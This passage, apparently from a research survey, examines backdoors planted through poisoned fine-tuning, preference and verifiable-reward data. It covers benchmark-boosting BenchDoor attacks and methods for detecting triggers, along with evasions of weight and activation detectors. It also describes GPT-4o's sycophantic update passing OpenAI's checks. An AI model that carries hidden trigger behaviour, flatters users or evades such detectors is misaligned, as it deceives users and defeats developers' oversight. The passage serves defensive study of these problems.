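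DPO sometimes disables an earlier backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), 2% poison in the supervised fine-tuning data planted a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts and hardly ever appeared on clean ones. After DPO on clean pairs, a clean reward model gave similar harm scores to answers with and without the trigger, so the tuning had disabled the backdoor. This study and the pretraining study differ in the stage of the poisoning, the planted behaviour and the tuning data, any of which could explain the different outcomes. A developer can't use a general benchmark to tell whether DPO has disabled a backdoor, because the models in the pretraining study scored normally while their backdoor was at full strength.

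### Poison in training on verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to improve reasoning, replaces the reward model with a program. The program checks the language model's solution to a mathematics problem or the code it writes, and gives a reward if the result is correct. An attacker has no preference pairs to corrupt but can still add poisoned training prompts.

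Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned prompts to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, about 2% on average, to create a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. They trained five models on mathematics, science or programming, with and without the poisoned prompts, and measured ability on benchmarks for the same subject. Their measure is plain accuracy averaged over eight sampled answers, although its name suggests a share of the original performance.

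| Model | Mathematics, clean | Mathematics, poisoned | Science, clean | Science, poisoned | Programming, clean | Programming, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.1% | 63.5% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.7% | 65.0% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.5% | 68.1% | 44.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.3% | 21.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% | 15.0% | 15.2% |
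| Llama3-8B | 37.9% | 38.1% | 33.9% | 33.5% | 32.4% | 33.2% |

The poisoned model scores higher than the cleanly trained model in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and is 0.2 points ahead on average. Clean training raised scores by an average of 3.3 points. A developer who compared a poisoned model with its starting point would see an improvement in all 15 cases.

With the trigger, the attack succeeded on 60.5% to 76.3% of harmful requests to the poisoned models, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for the cleanly trained models. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of eight answers is harmful, whereas the ability score is an average over eight answers. A single answer to a triggered request is therefore less likely to be harmful than these rates suggest.

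The poisoned model scores lower on safety with clean prompts in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but never by more than 0.6 points. This consistency is unlikely to be pure chance, although several comparisons share a model or a dataset and so aren't fully independent. A developer who trains one model has only one comparison, and could not conclude anything from a half-point difference.

The training method affects how well the damage stays hidden. Guo and colleagues also planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-3B through supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers. They averaged accuracy over MMLU, GPQA and two mathematics sets.

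| Qwen2.5-3B | Average ability score | Safety on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.6% | 33.6% |
| Supervised tuning, 50 poisoned examples | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| Supervised tuning, 100 poisoned examples | 43.2% | 27.6% |
| Supervised tuning, 200 poisoned examples | 42.7% | 25.5% |
| Verifiable rewards, 200 poisoned examples | 45.5% | 32.1% |

Supervised tuning with 200 examples lowered the model's ability score by 2.9 points and its safety score by 8.1 points on clean prompts. A safety test without the trigger would therefore have been more likely than an ability test to reveal a problem. Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of ability to supervised tuning itself, but their table doesn't include a model with clean supervised tuning, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the poison.

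The same comparison included Rando and Tramèr's poisoned-feedback method, which produced the weakest backdoor of the three. The proposed explanation is that this method has to corrupt the reward model first. A finding that verifiable rewards hide a backdoor well therefore may not apply to preference tuning.

The largest rise in score came with a reasoning model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Poisoned training on mathematics raised its score from 58.0% to 71.5%, while attack success on triggered prompts rose from 22.5% to 84.2%. Most of the gain in score presumably comes from the unpoisoned problems in the training set, but there is no run of this model trained only on clean data to confirm it.

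### Poisoned data that raises the score

An attacker can also use a higher benchmark score to persuade a developer to accept poisoned data. Suppose someone offers Tern's developer a free dataset that improves Tern's result on a well-known test. The developer tries it, sees the score go up and keeps the data, including the poisoned part. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* calls this a BenchDoor attack, which must both plant a backdoor and improve a benchmark score.

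The main experiments apply supervised fine-tuning to two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks. MMLU tests knowledge (5% poisoning rate), TweetEval asks for the sentiment of a tweet (10%), and FalseReject measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound risky, with a higher score for fewer refusals (2%). Each model is tested on each task in five scenarios, for 30 configurations in total. The benchmark score rose in all 30, and attack success on new triggered inputs ranged from 82.33% to 100%.

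Whether the attacker influences the test matters a great deal for these gains. In one scenario, the attacker supplies only training data, and the developer tests the model on an unaltered benchmark. In the other four, the attacker also influences the test.

| What the attacker controls and the developer does | Gain in benchmark score, points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only, clean benchmark | 2.28 to 37.26 | 91.67% to 100% |
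| Test set, and the developer trains on the test questions | 19.44 to 53.24 | 87.33% to 100% |
| Test set, and the developer trains on paraphrases of the questions | 19.16 to 42.76 | 94.33% to 100% |
| Test set, and the developer first removes paraphrases too close to the originals | 17.48 to 42.12 | 90.33% to 100% |
| Training data and test set, which the developer keeps separate | 14.76 to 46.76 | 82.33% to 100% |

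### The gain on a clean benchmark

Six configurations have an unaltered benchmark, and they are the most relevant to a developer who trusts a public test.

| Task | Model | Baseline | After poisoned training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B | 61.32% | 63.60% | 95.80% |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 4B | 55.48% | 59.08% | 100% |
| TweetEval | Qwen2.5-3B | 56.48% | 73.84% | 99.67% |
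| TweetEval | Gemma 3 4B | 52.04% | 72.60% | 100% |
| FalseReject | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.04% | 90.30% | 91.67% |
| FalseReject | Gemma 3 4B | 50.17% | 86.59% | 99.67% |

Knowledge scores change least, by two to four points. Training can teach a model within hours how a dataset labels tweets or which requests it should not refuse, but training on 20,000 exam questions adds little to what the model already knows.

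The baseline for MMLU and TweetEval is the model before fine-tuning. The published gain therefore combines two effects:

$$S_{\text{poisoned}} - S_{\text{before}} = \big(S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{before}}\big) + \big(S_{\text{poisoned}} - S_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the score of a model trained on an unpoisoned version of the same data. The first bracket is the benefit of the honest examples, and the second is the effect of the poison. The study has no such model, but it varies the poisoning rate for Qwen2.5-3B. As the rate rose, the gain on the clean benchmark shrank on all three tasks. The second bracket is therefore probably negative, meaning that the poison slightly reduces the gain from the honest 90% to 98% of the data.

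For FalseReject, the baseline is a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples from a general instruction dataset. It was trained on none of the examples that teach a model to answer risky-sounding requests, so the honest data can again improve on it substantially.

FalseReject also shows that a benchmark can miss a backdoor even when the backdoor causes the fault being tested. The planted behaviour is to refuse harmless requests about two sensitive health topics, but the clean benchmark for needless refusals contained no requests on those topics. Qwen's score rose from 53.04% to 90.30%, from which a developer would conclude that needless refusals had nearly disappeared. The model still refused 91.67% of new requests on the two topics.

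The researchers ran each configuration once and acknowledge that they don't know how much the results vary between runs. This matters most for the smallest gain, Qwen's 2.28 points on MMLU. That gain is somewhat larger than the sampling error for 5,000 questions, but a run with a different random seed might produce a larger or smaller one. Gains of 17 points or more are much too large for this to be a concern.

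### Gains on a test that the attacker has shaped

When the developer trains on the test questions, scores on MMLU and TweetEval reach 98.98% to 100%. Memorising the answers would produce these scores even without poison. The poisoned questions make up 5% of the MMLU test, so learning the attacker's answers to them can contribute at most five percentage points to a gain of 40 or more.

Altered labels also lower the baseline. Before training, Qwen scored 56.48% on the clean TweetEval test but 50.48% on the version in which a tenth of the examples had the attacker's labels. The measured gain from training then includes those six points. On FalseReject, by contrast, gains are smaller when the test includes requests on the target topics, because the scoring rewards helpful answers and the backdoor produces refusals.

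Developers often try to prevent memorisation by rewriting test questions or removing training examples that resemble them, but neither step helped much here. The filter removed any paraphrase that scored 0.7 or higher against a test question on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. Filtering changed the final scores by less than three points in every case compared with training on unfiltered paraphrases, and attack success stayed above 90%. This kind of filter detects copied wording, but neither the knowledge in a question nor the backdoor depends on exact wording.

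In the last scenario, the developer keeps training and test data strictly separate, but the attacker has put the same hidden cue in both. On MMLU and TweetEval, the cue indicates the correct answer. The models learn it and score at least 99.18%, although no test question contains the trigger. A score this high from a model with 3 or 4 billion parameters should itself arouse suspicion, and new exam questions from another source would probably show that the cue had inflated the score, but neither check would reveal whether the model has a backdoor.

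### Filters for the poisoned examples

The study also tested two common ways of finding poisoned examples in a training set. The first discards the examples whose inputs have the highest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, on the theory that tampered inputs look odd. The second discards the examples whose outputs have the highest training loss, on the theory that wrong answers are hard to learn.

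The researchers summarised each filter by its AUROC, the probability that the filter ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
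| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

Every value is below 0.5, so both filters did worse than guessing. When allowed to discard up to 5% of the clean examples, the perplexity filter found 2.8% of the poisoned ones for MMLU and none for the other two tasks. The poisoned inputs read more smoothly than the clean ones, especially in TweetEval, where generated texts appeared alongside real tweets.

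An AUROC of 0.000 means that practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so a filter that discarded the examples with the lowest loss would have separated the two almost perfectly. This is probably because the planted answers are all alike, which makes them easy to predict after two rounds of training. The researchers mention that filtering in the opposite direction may help. To try this, a developer would have to train on the suspect data first, and an attacker who knew of the check could vary the planted answers. It would still be sensible to read the examples with unusually low loss first.

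### The same attack through preference pairs

All 30 configurations use supervised fine-tuning. The study's DPO runs, in which the backdoor only partly generalized to new prompts, belong to the clean-benchmark scenario. The test compared the model's answers with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, so it measured how helpful the answers were judged to be, not what the model knew.

| Model | Helpfulness before DPO | Helpfulness after poisoned DPO | Attack success before | Attack success after |
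|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 39.4% | 40.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 76.5% | 1% | 7% |

Both scores rose, again relative to the model before this stage of training, but DPO on clean pairs might have raised them just as much or more. The attack was much weaker than with supervised tuning. The researchers suggest this is because DPO only trains a model to prefer one answer to another, whereas supervised tuning makes the planted answer more probable. The experiment covered only two models, with one run each, so it doesn't establish how strong such a backdoor could become with other settings.

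## Tests that look for the backdoor itself, and evidence from deployed models

Some tests for a backdoor try candidate triggers and compare the model's answers. Anyone who can send prompts to the model can run these tests. Other tests examine the model's weights, or its internal activity while it processes a prompt, which requires the model files.

### The same prompts with and without a candidate trigger

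In a paired test, the model answers each of $n$ prompts twice, once as it stands and once with a candidate trigger $t$ added. If $s$ is the score of an answer, the result is the average change:

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(x_i + t) - s(x_i)\big]$$

If $t$ is the real trigger, every prompt in the second run contains it, so the test measures the whole gap between triggered and clean prompts. An ordinary average shows only the fraction $q$ of that gap.

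*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested models that had learned from poisoned pretraining documents to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured how much adding the trigger to 300 prompts raised the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 means the text is visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

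These researchers knew the trigger, and a tester who knows it needs very few prompts. Tern delivers its sales pitch on 82% of triggered prompts, so three prompts containing the secret word would all fail to produce the pitch only about 0.6% of the time. A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to try many candidates. Trying each of 200,000 dictionary words on three prompts takes 600,000 answers. If Tern also gives its pitch in one ordinary answer in a thousand, about 600 harmless words will produce at least one pitch by chance, and a second round with ten prompts each would rule out nearly all of them. A patient tester could therefore find a single-word trigger. If the trigger were two words in a fixed order, there would be 40 billion candidates and 120 billion answers to collect.

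A negative result rules out only the triggers that the tester tried, and only for behaviour that affects the score. The attack by Wang and colleagues made answers longer when the trigger was present, but the average score from a clean reward model hardly changed. Testers who don't know what to look for can record several properties, such as length, refusals and company names, though each extra measure brings more false alarms.

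### Prompts that resemble the trigger

A tester is more likely to come across a string resembling the trigger than the trigger itself, so a backdoor is harder to find if only the exact string activates it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* measures this specificity with near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but different string on which the model behaves normally. An attacker wants this figure to be high so that similar strings rarely activate the backdoor.

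In one experiment, the researchers continued the pretraining of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. Both attacks succeeded, while near-trigger accuracy and accuracy on clean prompts stayed high. The Llama fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, which probably helped the model distinguish requests with the trigger from those without it. Dutta and colleagues instead altered existing pairs about violent requests, and found more unintended harm as the poisoning rate rose.

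Other backdoors respond to much looser matches. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored models on random selections of tokens from their five-token trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded often when at least three of the five were present, and Phi-4-mini-instruct was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models.

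These results may conflict less than they appear to, because a lookalike string may share no tokens with the trigger, while a partial trigger contains some of its actual tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{23}$ five-token sequences, too many for a tester to try. If one correct token is enough half the time, the tester can instead go through the vocabulary one token at a time. But some models have high near-trigger accuracy, so a tester can't count on this, and a handful of failed guesses is no evidence that the model is clean.

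### A contest to find planted triggers

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that measured how well outsiders can search for backdoors. The organisers used reinforcement learning on poisoned harmlessness data to tune five 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, each with a different trigger that unlocked harmful answers. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that, when added to any question, made the answers as harmful as possible. They could use a clean reward model to score the answers.

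The organisers tested each submitted string on about 2,300 private questions. They averaged the clean reward model's scores for each model and added the five averages, and the lowest total won. The last column below gives each total as a share of the drop that the planted triggers caused.

| String added to every question | Total score | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
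| The planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |
| First team | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second team | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third team | −20.4 | 65% |
| Seventh team | −11.6 | 48% |
| Eighth team | 0.4 | 23% |
| Twelfth team | 12.7 | −1% |

The second team found one of the five triggers exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. The first team did better overall without finding any trigger exactly. For one model, it found a string that shares no token with the planted trigger and drew even more harmful answers than the trigger did. A string that elicits harmful answers is therefore not necessarily the planted trigger. Finding one also does not prove that somebody poisoned the model, because optimised strings can get past the safety training of unpoisoned models too.

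As a baseline, five random strings tested on a separate set of questions produced on average about 17% of the planted triggers' effect. In the first model, they lowered the average reward from 2.78 to −0.50, while the real trigger lowered it to −12.09. A paired test that compares a candidate trigger only with the unaltered prompt could therefore mistake ordinary sensitivity to strange text for a backdoor. The eighth team's strings did little better than the random ones, and the four teams below it did no better.

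The contest was also easier than a real audit. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and a month before the deadline the organisers told them that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English. The poisoning rate was 25%, five times the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's attack begins to work. The two best teams compared the five models, which all came from the same base model. The tokens whose internal representations differed most between models were likely to belong to a trigger. For four of the models, this cut the first team's candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer is unlikely to have several such models that differ only in how they were poisoned.

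Even so, five of the twelve teams found almost nothing in models that were known to be poisoned. An earlier contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gave entrants the planted outputs and asked for the exact prompts that produced them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites the contest's result that gradient-based search on Pythia models recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random. One team's failure to find a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't have one.

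### Scanning a model for its own trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft extract candidate triggers from the model instead of guessing them. Their scanner needs the model files and the ability to run the model, but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. A backdoored model often outputs poisoned training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model selects words, then collects the fragments that recur most often. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of an active backdoor: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and, in a paired test, its answers differ sharply from those it gives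 to the same prompts without the fragment.

Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the test included only 13 unpoisoned models. The true false-positive rate could therefore be well above zero, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. A false alarm does limited harm, though, because the scanner outputs a candidate trigger that the developer can check. Scanning also leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce performance on clean inputs.

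Tern's developer started with a 1% probability of poisoning. A passed helpfulness test lowers that to 0.98%, while a negative scan would lower it to 0.12% if the scanner misses five backdoors in 41 and never flags a clean model. The scan estimate assumes that Tern's backdoor resembles the ones in the scanner's own evaluation, which there is reason to doubt.

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. The DPO loss contains the probability of an answer given a prompt, $\pi(y \mid x)$, but no term for the prompt itself, and reinforcement learning also rewards only answers. Neither method directly trains the model to write out a prompt containing the secret word. A scan that relies on memorised prompts may therefore recover fewer triggers from preference-tuned models, unless the same prompts also appeared in an earlier stage of training.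 An active backdoor might still produce detectable signs, but the scanner would have no short list of candidate triggers to test for them.

The method also works best for fixed strings, because a trigger that is a topic or a situation has no single wording to recover. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity. They worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, so finding no trigger this way is almost no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

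Developers may already run a malware scan on the model files they download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such a scan looks for code that runs when someone loads the model. A backdoor learned in training is part of the weights and contains no such code.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar's method dispenses even with running the suspect model. It compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted model from the same base and asks which token the changes affect most. For one weight matrix, the score of token $k$ is

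$$z(k) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the difference between the two models' matrices, and $x_k$ is the vector representing the token at that point in the trusted base model. Their product shows how much the training changed the network's response to the token. The mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ come from the same calculation on several fine-tuned models known to be clean. The tester takes each token's highest score across the early layers and reports the top-scoring token.

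Without the correction for clean models, the method recovered nothing, because every fine-tune of the same base model amplifies similar directions. The uncorrected rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar planted backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, that made them agree with a user's wrong answer to questions about capital cities. The detection method identified a token from the real trigger in 14 out of 14 cases. A version that adjusts for the overall size of the weight changes also flagged none of six clean models, while the unadjusted version flagged two. Six models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a method that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still flag none of six about one time in twenty. Like the Microsoft scanner, the method does not reduce the model's performance on clean inputs.

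Khilar also built attacks against the method, and two of them defeated it. The first confined the backdoor to layers outside the scanned range and disguised the rest, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. The second penalised the telltale signal during training, which reduced recovery to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength tried. In the second attack, the backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on clean prompts was 88% with or without the penalty. A tester therefore could not have learned from a utility score that the scan had become unreliable.

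Both evasions require control over the training process, which a dishonest annotator lacks. The method is therefore more promising against poisoned preference data than its failures suggest. However, Khilar tested it only on supervised fine-tuning, with the trigger in 12.5% of the examples. Preference tuning usually changes the weights less, so the signal might be weaker.

The other open question is whether weight analysis works on large models. Khilar makes no claims about models much larger than a billion parameters. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also screens weights without running the model, but it examines the small add-on matrices that many people use to customise open models. According to Khilar, detection of this general kind has fallen from an AUROC of 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for those with 7 billion. TrojAI, a research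 programme on detecting backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models and degrades significantly on large ones. A clean result from the weights alone would therefore be hard to interpret for a large preference-tuned model.

### Screening prompts by the model's internal activity

A developer can also watch for the trigger while the model is in use. A detector monitors the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads a prompt, and flags unusual ones. The developer doesn't need a list of candidate triggers, because anyone who uses the backdoor has to supply the trigger.

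These detectors can be very accurate on known triggers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROC values above 0.94 for several methods on a simple trigger that the model had learned well. A more complex, context-dependent trigger was harder for activation-based methods to detect. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so a developer who switches off such a feature may leave the backdoor working. The researchers in that study also had examples of triggered prompts to learn from.

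*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) relaxes this requirement. In all eight of its backdoored models, the detector ranked the group of prompts with the trigger well above a baseline of random groups, and also above its near misses. In one model, the trigger was a user's obsession with a certain series of novels, and two related groups of prompts also stood out clearly from harmless ones. A tester who works through a broad list of topics could therefore find one related to the trigger without knowing the exact trigger. This helps with triggers that a search over strings would miss, but a negative result applies only to the topics on the list.

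Prompt screening makes a model less useful on ordinary prompts because it flags some of them by mistake. *LoRAScan* (2026) tested its detector on 12,475 backdoor prompts and as many clean ones. The detector caught 98.49% of the backdoor prompts and wrongly flagged 3.41% of the clean ones. ONION, an older method, caught 72.10% and wrongly flagged 5.61%. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which covers models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right, found false-positive rates of 5.2% to 7.6% on models without any backdoor.

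Even at those rates, most alarms would be false because triggers are so rare. If Tern's secret word occurs in one prompt in a million, a detector with LoRAScan's accuracy would raise about 34,000 false alarms for every real one. Blocking every flagged prompt would leave 3.4% of ordinary questions unanswered, which would show up in a helpfulness test. The backdoor itself barely lowers the score on the same test. A developer who judged the defended and undefended versions of Tern by clean utility alone would therefore keep the undefended one.

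It might be more workable to log the flagged prompts and look for recurring words. Even if the log stays empty, the model may have a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used yet or the detector doesn't recognise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* notes that an attacker can defeat activation-based detectors by training the model to process clean and triggered prompts alike. Like the evasions in Khilar's study, this requires control of the training process.

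Some developers prefer to look for poisoned examples before training. Filtering the data doesn't require knowing the trigger either, but the filters tested in the BenchDoor study did worse than guessing at identifying poisoned examples.

### Whether later clean tuning removes a backdoor

Developers could skip detection and tune the model once more on data they trust if clean training reliably erased backdoors, but the evidence is divided. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, about 90 poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning were enough to plant a backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests. Clean DPO disabled the backdoor. Reinforcement learning on clean harmlessness pairs also disabled it, and attack success fell almost to zero in every model size tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

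*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on the other side. It popularised the name "sleeper agent" for a model that switches to a hidden behaviour when its input contains a trigger. As Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise, the backdoors withstood supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* adds that the backdoors in that study were more likely to persist in larger models. In its own experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

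| Study | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Obeying harmful requests | DPO or reinforcement learning on harmlessness pairs | Success fell to almost zero |
| *Sleeper Agents* | A fixed hostile sentence, or insecure program code | Supervised, reinforcement and adversarial safety training | Persisted |
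| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | A harmful shell command | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety pairs, reinforcement learning | Persisted |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Switching from English to German | More pretraining | Weakened slowly |

One possible explanation is how closely the clean data matches the planted behaviour. Many harmlessness pairs contain a harmful request and favour the safer answer. They train the model directly against obeying such requests, and this effect may carry over to prompts with the trigger. Clean pairs contain no shell commands that download an attacker's program and no fixed hostile sentences, so training on them would probably do little to change what the model does after the trigger. Similarly, more pairs about limescale and kettles would not train Tern against sales pitches that appear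 only with the secret word. This explanation remains a guess because the studies also differ in model size and in the amount of poison, and no experiment has varied the conditions one at a time.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, arguing from the finding that poisoning both stages works better than poisoning either alone. With reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, but the attack largely succeeded in the bigger models when the supervised data was also poisoned. This shows that a backdoor survives a second stage that is itself poisoned, but not that it survives a clean stage in a form that someone can later revive.

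Another experiment in the same paper addresses that question more directly, and its result suggests the opposite answer. The researchers put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned supervised stage and reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model, and the later poison did not reactivate the backdoor. For that model and behaviour, clean DPO came close to removing the backdoor, although a different kind of later training might have reactivated it.

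None of these four studies applies clean preference tuning to a model backdoored through preference pairs, the case Tern's developer would want to know about. A developer who retunes a model as a precaution would need a paired test to check the result, which again requires the trigger.

### Deployed models and the GPT-4o update

Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far in models they had trained or modified for the purpose. Their experiments include no confirmed case of a deployed assistant backdoored through its preference data, and they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. Outsiders can't apply the weight and activation tests to a commercial model they can reach only through an API.

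In 2025, a well-documented tuning fault passed OpenAI's ordinary checks. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later withdrew the update. The fault was not a backdoor, because nobody had planted it and it appeared in ordinary conversations without a trigger.

The first of OpenAI's two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, announced the rollback and promised changes to training, more evaluations and more ways for users to test a model before its release. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, found it "relatively thin". He welcomed the second, which he linked to on 2 May, because it described in detail how the company trains and tests its updates.

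The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, reports that the company's offline evaluations "generally looked good", especially those that test behaviour. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The update had therefore passed both fixed tests and something close to a win-rate test judged by real users.

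OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The A/B test probably had the same bias, because users who reward agreement in training will also reward it in a trial. A judge that prefers long answers would likewise favour the length attack.

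The sycophancy in OpenAI's update differed from a backdoor because it affected clean prompts. The shortfall was in $D_c$, so a test aimed at sycophancy could have measured it with ordinary questions. OpenAI's tests missed it because they did not adequately measure that quality, whereas tests of a backdoored model can measure the right quality and still miss the fault because the prompts lack the trigger. ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time, and any of them could run into the flattery. If the flattery had appeared only when a prompt contained a secret word, hardly any of them would have seen it.
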